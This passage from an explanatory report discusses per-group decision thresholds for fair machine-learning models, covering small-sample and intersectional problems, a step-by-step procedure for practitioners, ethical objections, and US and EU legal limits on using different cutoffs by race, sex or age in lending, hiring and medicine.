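The researchers tested SAFER on five tabular datasets against an ordinary penalty on all gaps. Among settings that at least halved the average significant excess, they compared log loss, which is lower when predicted probabilities are better. SAFER's advantage was largest on a version of the census income data with 228 intersectional groups and about five truly positive training records per group, where its loss was 0.383 and the ordinary penalty's was 0.411. On a larger census task with about 100 positives per group, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.520 for SAFER and 0.522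 for the ordinary penalty.

The test could confirm almost no gaps in the German bank data, which had 500 training records and 32 groups. SAFER kept the loss at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. A version that did not take the evidence into account reached about 0.69, the same loss as giving everyone a probability of 50%, so it had made the model useless in order to remove gaps that may not have existed.

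These comparisons favour SAFER somewhat, because they measure fairness with the same quantity that SAFER is designed to reduce, and that quantity counts unconfirmed gaps as zero. SAFER also retrains the model, so a lender can't use it on a vendor's scores. It assumes a fixed threshold, normally 50%, so a lender that changes the threshold must retrain the model.

A lender could apply the same principle to thresholds by giving a group its own threshold only if its TPR at the shared one differs significantly from the target. With a TPR near 80%, the difference would have to be about 20 points for a group with 15 positives, 6 points for one with 150 and 2 points for one with 1,500. Testing 60 groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce about three false alarms. Correcting for that would raise the difference required for the smallest group to about 35 points.

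### Gaps hidden at intersections

Merging and size cutoffs both replace narrow groups with broad ones, and the earlier example with young women and older men showed that broad groups can hide a gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a more extreme example with two races and two genders, each half of the population and independent of each other. A rule approves all Black men and white women and refuses all Black women and white men. It approves exactly half of men, women, Black people and white people, so it looks fair when race and gender are checked separately. If truly positive people are spread evenly across the four combinations of race and gender, the rule also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute separately.

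A lender that merged these four groups by gender or by race would find nothing to correct. The iterative method of Zhang and colleagues would also stop immediately if its list contained only the broad groups. It is safer to keep the intersectional groups and pull each one partly towards a broader group, because a large gap in the data then still moves the threshold.

Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect model can be fair to every conceivable group, because the people it misjudges are themselves a group. They therefore check only groups defined by simple rules on protected attributes. They also prove that finding the worst-treated of these groups can be computationally infeasible when there are too many to list.

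Their proof also suggests a practical check. The lender trains an ordinary model on the truly negative people to predict the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the model does clearly better than always guessing the more common decision, the people for whom it predicts the less common one are a group with an unusual FPR. Doing the same with the truly positive people checks the TPR. The lender should confirm any group it finds on other records, since a search through many groups can find differences that are due to chance.

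### What the smallest groups lose

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so very small groups have little effect. They argue that some such allowance is statistically necessary. But a group whose truly negative members are 1% of the population can then have a false positive rate 40 percentage points above average and still pass a limit of half a point on the weighted gap.

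The objection applies to nearly every remedy. Suppose a group has 15 actual positives in its data, and the shared threshold would give it a TPR of 60% against a target of 80%.

| Remedy | The group's true TPR |
|---|---|
| Its own threshold | 80% on average, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points |
| Shared threshold, because the group is below the minimum size | 60% |
| Blended threshold, with a weight of 13% on its own | about 63% |
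| Merged with a group of 45 positives for which the shared threshold is right | about 65% |
| Own threshold only if the gap is significant | 60% about six times in ten |

The last row holds because 15 people are often too few to confirm even a gap of 20 points. In this case the noisy threshold is the best of the five, since its error is about 10 points rather than 20. Shrinkage and size cutoffs reduce the average error across many groups, but they leave most of the gap in place for the groups that differ most from the rest. A lender can't easily identify these groups from 15 records.

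The only complete remedy is more labelled data. The lender could pool records with other lenders, or collect outcomes for small groups first. SAFER's paper states that its method has the same limit, since it leaves a real gap in a small group uncorrected if the data can't confirm it. A lender that uses any of these rules should therefore report such a group as "too few records to tell", not as fair.

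### A procedure for practitioners

The steps below use a target TPR of 80% and a slack of 5 points. Other targets change the numbers but not the order.

1. **Decide the rules first.** Choose the fairness condition, the slack, the groups and any mergers before looking at error rates. Include the intersectional groups.
2. **Split the records.** Set aside test records, split by group and outcome. Use a separate part for the thresholds, or cross-fitting if small groups would otherwise have too few positives.
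3. **Count positives and negatives in each group.** Use the Beta formula to work out how far each group's threshold is likely to miss.
4. **Measure the gaps at the shared threshold, with margins of error.** If the gaps are already within the slack and the margins are narrow, keep the shared threshold.
5. **Set the thresholds by group size.** With at least 250 positives and much larger groups to compare with, a group can have its own threshold. Below that, blend it with the threshold of the closest broader group.
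6. **Treat very small groups separately.** With fewer than about 15 positives, the data can't support a reliable choice. Use the broader group's threshold unless the measured gap is very large, send borderline cases to a person, and start collecting more records.
7. **Check that the promise is realistic.** For the groups with their own thresholds, draw TPRs from their Beta distributions 10,000 times and count how often the gap exceeds 5 points. If that happens in more than 5% of draws, collect more data or announce a larger slack.
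8. **Test once.** Measure every original group on the test records, including the merged ones, and search for hidden groups by predicting the decisions from protected attributes. Publish the number of positives and negatives next to each rate.
9. **Repeat when new outcomes arrive.** Add the old test records to the calibration data, set new ones aside, and give groups that have grown more weight on their own thresholds.

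## Is it fair, and is it legal, to use a different threshold for each group?

To use any of these methods, a lender must be allowed to look up an applicant's group and apply that group's cutoff. Many people think using different cutoffs is unfair, however well it works. In US hiring and lending, it is also usually illegal when the groups are races or sexes.

### Who pays for a poor prediction

The main argument for separate thresholds is that the decision-maker, rather than the applicants, should bear the consequences when a model can't tell good risks from bad ones. Group C in the lending example repays as often as group A, but the lender knows less about its members. With one cutoff, the lender refuses 20% of the good borrowers in group C and 10% of those in group A. Applicants can't fix this, because they don't choose what the lender records or how it builds its model. Hardt and colleagues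 describe their method as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker, who can reduce that uncertainty.

A lender that only maximises profit may have little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, because better data can cost more than they would earn. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in the others, and it absorbs the losses from extra defaults until its predictions improve. Equalised odds puts more pressure on the lender, because poor predictions for one group reduce its profit on all the others.

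A single threshold can also discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who usually prefer single thresholds, describe a bank that wants to avoid minority borrowers. It scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If the people in each neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their race, the scores are calibrated in every group. But the bank still refuses creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. An inexperienced designer who leaves out important information can cause the same harm by accident.

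### Same score, different decision

To give groups A and B the same TPR of 90%, the lender refuses people in group A who score 40 and approves people in group B who score 40, although both have a 40% chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel think that a decision-maker should estimate risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. The estimate can use protected traits such as gender, as long as the same standard then applies to everyone. Wisconsin, for example, has used gender-specific tools because gender-neutral scores overstate women's risk of reoffending.

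Supporters of equal opportunity instead compare people who would repay. At the shared cutoff, they have a 60% chance of a loan in group B and a 90% chance in group A. The lender can't equalise both comparisons. The case for separate thresholds is stronger for group C, where a better model would give different scores to people who now all score 60. It is weaker for group B, where the scores are as informative as the example allows and more of the applicants are unlikely to repay.

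Approval also doesn't always benefit the borrower. Six in ten of the extra borrowers in group B will default, which may leave them worse off than if they had been refused. But Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards are sometimes justified, for example if they improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They don't think equal error rates are a good guide to when that is the case.

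### What a gap in error rates can't show

Error rates depend on who applies as well as on how the lender treats them. Suppose 400 more people who score 10 apply in group A, and the lender refuses them all. Group A's FPR falls from 40% to 21% and its TPR from 90% to 84%, although every earlier applicant gets the same decision as before. The rates average over everyone in the group, while discrimination concerns the people near the cutoff. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

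Hardt and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of the error rates can't settle whether a score is unfair. They compare two models:

- The first uses a person's financial record and a fact that only reveals their group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession.
- The second uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and fully determines a person's chance of repaying.

Hardt and colleagues choose numbers that give two models the same pattern of scores, groups and outcomes. In one group 88% of people repay, and in the other 12% do. To give both groups a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%, the cutoff must be an 88% chance of repaying in the first group and a 12% chance in the second. In the first model, these cutoffs remove ancestry from the decision, so people with the same financial record get the same answer. In the second, they hold equally wealthy people to very different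 standards, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action. They conclude that a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove unfairness, and that equal rates don't prove fairness.

Recorded outcomes can be wrong. Police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences, so error rates that are equal when measured against arrests may differ when measured against what people did. This also affects single thresholds, because the risk scores come from the same records. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting outcomes less open to this bias, such as arrests for violent crime.

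### Making some groups worse off

Equalised odds can make error rates equal without helping anyone. In the example with groups E, F and G, it made decisions worse in F and G and left E's error rate unchanged.

Hardt and colleagues would answer that the loss gives the decision-maker a reason to improve its predictions for group E, and Small and colleagues agree. This argument is reasonable for a bank, which loses money until it improves. It is much weaker for a hospital, where missed diagnoses harm patients in groups F and G, or for a buyer that can't change its vendor's model. Equal opportunity is easier to defend in those settings, because a hospital can choose a target TPR at least as high as its best group's and accept more false alarms.

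### Decisions by lottery

Equalised odds usually needs randomised thresholds, so two people in the same group with the same score can get different decisions. Nachum and Jiang (2019) point out in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* that this looks capricious if each person gets one random draw, and that people can exploit it if they may reapply until they are accepted. A lender could prevent this exploitation by keeping each person's first draw.

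Small and colleagues also object that tiny differences in score matter too much. In their credit data, a white borrower with a score of 25 has a 50% chance of a loan and one with 24.5 has none, although the second is only 1.03 times as likely to default. Their other objection is that some chances of approval exist only in certain groups. Some white borrowers have a 50% chance, which no black borrower can have, and some black borrowers have a 97.2% chance, which no white borrower can have. Small and colleagues propose a condition that rules this out, equalised individual odds, which requires that any chance of approval available to someone in one group is also available, at some score, to people in every other group.

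Their smoother rule lets the chance rise with the score. If *p* is the old fixed chance, the simplest version climbs in a straight line from 0 at the lower threshold to *p* at

lower threshold + (1 − *p*) × (upper threshold − lower threshold),

and then in a steeper or shallower line to 100% at the upper threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 20 and 60 and *p* is 25%. The chance reaches 25% at a score of 50 and 100% at 60. Someone who scores 30 has an 8% chance and someone who scores 55 has a 63% chance, where both had 25% before. The average over the range is still 25%. The lender then has to adjust the thresholds, because people's scores aren't spread evenly.

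Small and colleagues also tested this on COMPAS scores with four groups (two races by two sexes). Under the fixed lottery, white men with scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. The smooth rules removed this flat stretch and barely changed accuracy or the gap in error rates.

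But the smooth rule doesn't fully achieve equalised individual odds. The group with the lowest ROC curve still has a single cutoff, so each member's chance is either 0% or 100%. That group was Hispanic borrowers in the credit data and black men in the COMPAS data. A lender that objects to lotteries in principle has to accept some slack or use equal opportunity.

### When a stricter limit hurts the group it protects

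Nachum and Jiang show that a stricter limit on the gap can hurt some members of the disadvantaged group. They call a method slack-consistent if each person's chance of approval moves in only one direction as the allowed gap (the slack) shrinks.

Their counterexample uses demographic parity and two equally large groups, here called P and Q. In both groups, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In group P, 60% of people who score below 0.5 are truly positive, as are none of those between 0.5 and 0.75 and all of those above 0.75. In group Q, only the people between 0.25 and 0.75 are truly positive. The lender wants as few wrong decisions as possible. Working through the example gives a cutoff of 0.25 for group Q at every level of slack, so the lender always approves 75% of that group. Group P's cutoff moves around:

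| Slack | Cutoff for group P | Share of group P approved | Applicant in group P who scores 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points or more | 0.75 | 25% | refused |
| 40 points | 0.65 | 35% | refused |
| 30 points | 0 | 100% | approved |
| 10 points | 0.15 | 85% | approved |
| 0 | 0.25 | 75% | refused |

Without a fairness condition, the lender approves far fewer people in group P than in group Q. Tightening the slack to 30 points gets the applicant in the last column approved, but tightening it to zero gets them refused again. This happens because of the poor scores in the middle of group P's range. A very high cutoff and no cutoff both work fairly well, so as the slack tightens, the best choice jumps from a very high cutoff to none, then rises gradually.

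Nachum and Jiang found the same behaviour in most of their tests with logistic regression on census income, COMPAS and community crime data, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. They also proved that it can't happen with two groups if each score equals the true share of positives among people in that group with that score, and if the lender can use randomised thresholds. The proof relies on each group's cost curve having no dents. The exact method removes dents by randomising between thresholds, so it should also avoid the problem. A lender that uses only fixed thresholds risks the inconsistency, but it can check for it by computing the thresholds at several levels of slack before it picks one.

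### US employment law

Employers face the clearest ban. *Discriminatory Use of Test Scores* (Blakely, 2014) recounts how concern about hiring tests grew as it became clear that they regularly shut minority workers out of jobs. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service responded by reporting aptitude scores as percentiles within each racial group, so an employer that used one cutoff was in effect using a different threshold for each race. Congress outlawed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The U.S. Code (2011) makes it unlawful for an employer to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests, or to adjust the scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when an employer means well, and it remains law as of December 2026.

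The ban may not cover every hiring model. An online skills test is plainly a test, but a score that software computes from a CV may not be. Even then, an employer that set different cutoffs for women and men would be subject to the general rule against treating applicants differently because of sex.

Age is not on the list. The separate law on age discrimination protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court decided in 2004 that this law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones.

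Employers may also be liable for disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not defend a pass-fail exam that disproportionately excluded black candidates by pointing to a balanced final result, because the law protects each individual's opportunity to compete.

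Trying to avoid disparate impact can itself be illegal. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. White candidates did much better than black and Hispanic ones, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The majority reasoned that, because the 1991 ban stops employers from rescoring a test by race, they can't discard the test to change the racial mix either.

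An employer can still choose a better test or a different cutoff for everyone. In the lending example, lowering the shared cutoff from 60 to 40 would cut the TPR gap from 30 points to 10. But it would widen the FPR gap from 45 points to 60 and raise the number of wrong decisions from 824 to 972. Separate thresholds eliminated the TPR gap with 885 wrong decisions.

### US credit law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the rules under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* prohibit lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits it. A separate cutoff for each race is therefore illegal, even though credit is the standard example in the research. A lender may still use such data to test itself for discrimination, but it may not use group thresholds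 to close a gap it finds.

Age is different because a credit scoring system may use it as a predictor if the system is statistically sound and doesn't count age against applicants aged 62 or over. Lenders may also favour this group, so they may give it a lower cutoff. A lower cutoff meant to help people under 25 is harder to justify, because programmes that favour people under 62 have to meet special conditions.

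Lenders might group people by something neutral, such as neighbourhood, and set the cutoffs to close racial gaps. This is risky under the current rules, which bar neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected trait if the lender intends them to advantage or disadvantage people by that trait. Wanting to reduce the racial gap could itself be evidence of this intent.

For-profit lenders used to have another option, called a special purpose credit programme. They could write a plan for people who probably wouldn't get credit under their usual standards and limit it to, for example, one racial group. Under a rule the CFPB published in April 2026, these programmes can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to the agency's summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*.

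### The retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and the CFPB removed it from the credit rules in April 2026. The CFPB's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the Act has no language about effects and that the old rule relied only on congressional reports from the 1970s. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged. It also told Congress that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable.

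Consumer groups object strongly to the rule. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* calls the Act a landmark civil rights law and concludes that the rule guts the CFPB's fair lending enforcement. Four organisations sued in May 2026 (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on July 21, 2026. The Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the written arguments run until January 12, 2027, and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually.

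Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Supreme Court has also recognised disparate-impact claims under housing law, which covers mortgages. KPMG (2026) notes that the new credit rule leaves housing law and state laws unchanged.

None of these changes makes separate thresholds by race or sex more lawful, because the ban on using race and sex remains. Disparate impact liability gave lenders a reason to look for gaps and reduce them by neutral means, such as better data, and without it they have less reason to look.

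### European Union law

The EU has separate rules for using sensitive data to find bias and for using it to make decisions. Its data protection law, the GDPR, generally bans processing data on race or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions such as explicit consent. The ban does not cover sex or age.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and hiring. They may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to the organisations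 that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. A company should check the consolidated text before relying on either version.

This exception fits choosing the thresholds much better than applying them. A provider could use racial data to choose the thresholds and then delete it. But applying them means knowing the race of every new applicant for as long as the system is in use, which is hard to square with a duty to delete. Article 22 of the GDPR is a further obstacle, because it bars fully automated decisions with serious effects from relying on sensitive data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

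Discrimination law also applies, including to thresholds that differ by sex. In 1995, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a German rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men for certain jobs. In 1997, it accepted a similar rule that allowed for individual circumstances. Automatically applying a lower cutoff to women in hiring looks more like the rule the Court rejected. In 2011, the Court struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

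### Barred, contested and open uses

| Use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cutoffs by race or sex on US employment tests | Barred |
| Cutoffs by race or sex in US credit | Barred |
| Cutoffs by race in decisions by US public bodies | Barred in nearly all cases, because the Constitution requires a compelling reason |
| Fully automated decisions with cutoffs by race in the EU | Barred without explicit consent or a specific law |
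| Cutoffs by sex on hiring scores that may not be "tests" (US) | Contested, with a high risk |
| Neutral groups chosen to close a racial gap in US credit | Contested |
| A lower credit cutoff for people aged 62 or over (US) | Allowed |
| Cutoffs by sex or age in medical screening | Mostly open |
| Cutoffs by text length in AI-text detection | Open |

Medicine has long used different cutoffs for different groups. Doctors diagnose anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men, because healthy women have lower levels. Such a cutoff is easy to defend if it reflects a biological difference and helps the patients it applies to. Adjusting for race is much more controversial. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended dropping race from the standard formula for kidney function, because it made black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same test result.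 A hospital that wants separate thresholds by race should expect similar objections, and it needs evidence that the thresholds improve care for each group.

Text length is not a protected trait, so a detector can use different thresholds for short and long texts. Using different thresholds for different writing styles is riskier. If most texts in a style category are by people writing in a second language, a higher false positive rate for that category could amount to indirect discrimination by national origin. The developer should check whose writing is in each category before setting the thresholds.

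### Thresholds based on a few dozen records

Sample size matters only where the law allows separate thresholds, because a small sample makes them harder to defend. Suppose a lender sets a group's threshold from 29 good borrowers, with a target TPR of 80%. About one time in eleven, the group's true TPR will be below 70%. In that case, if the shared threshold would have given the group 80%, the lender has treated its members differently and made them worse off.

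US credit rules make this a legal problem as well as a statistical one. A lender may use age in a scoring system only if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), this means the lender must develop and validate the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. A lender would struggle to show that its system was sound for an age band with 29 good borrowers unless it also used data from neighbouring bands.

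Small samples also make it hard to prove that a correction was needed. If the TPR is 70% across 29 people's records and 80% elsewhere, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. That would be weak evidence under *Ricci*, which requires a strong basis in evidence. In the EU, a provider would find it hard to argue that processing sensitive data is strictly necessary to correct a bias that it can't confirm from the data.

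The same uncertainty makes it just as hard for an applicant from a small group to prove that the shared threshold is unfair. The legal risk therefore falls mainly on companies that set separate thresholds, which gives companies a reason to keep the shared threshold for small groups even when it treats those groups badly. Collecting more outcome data for those groups carries much less legal risk than setting a separate threshold.
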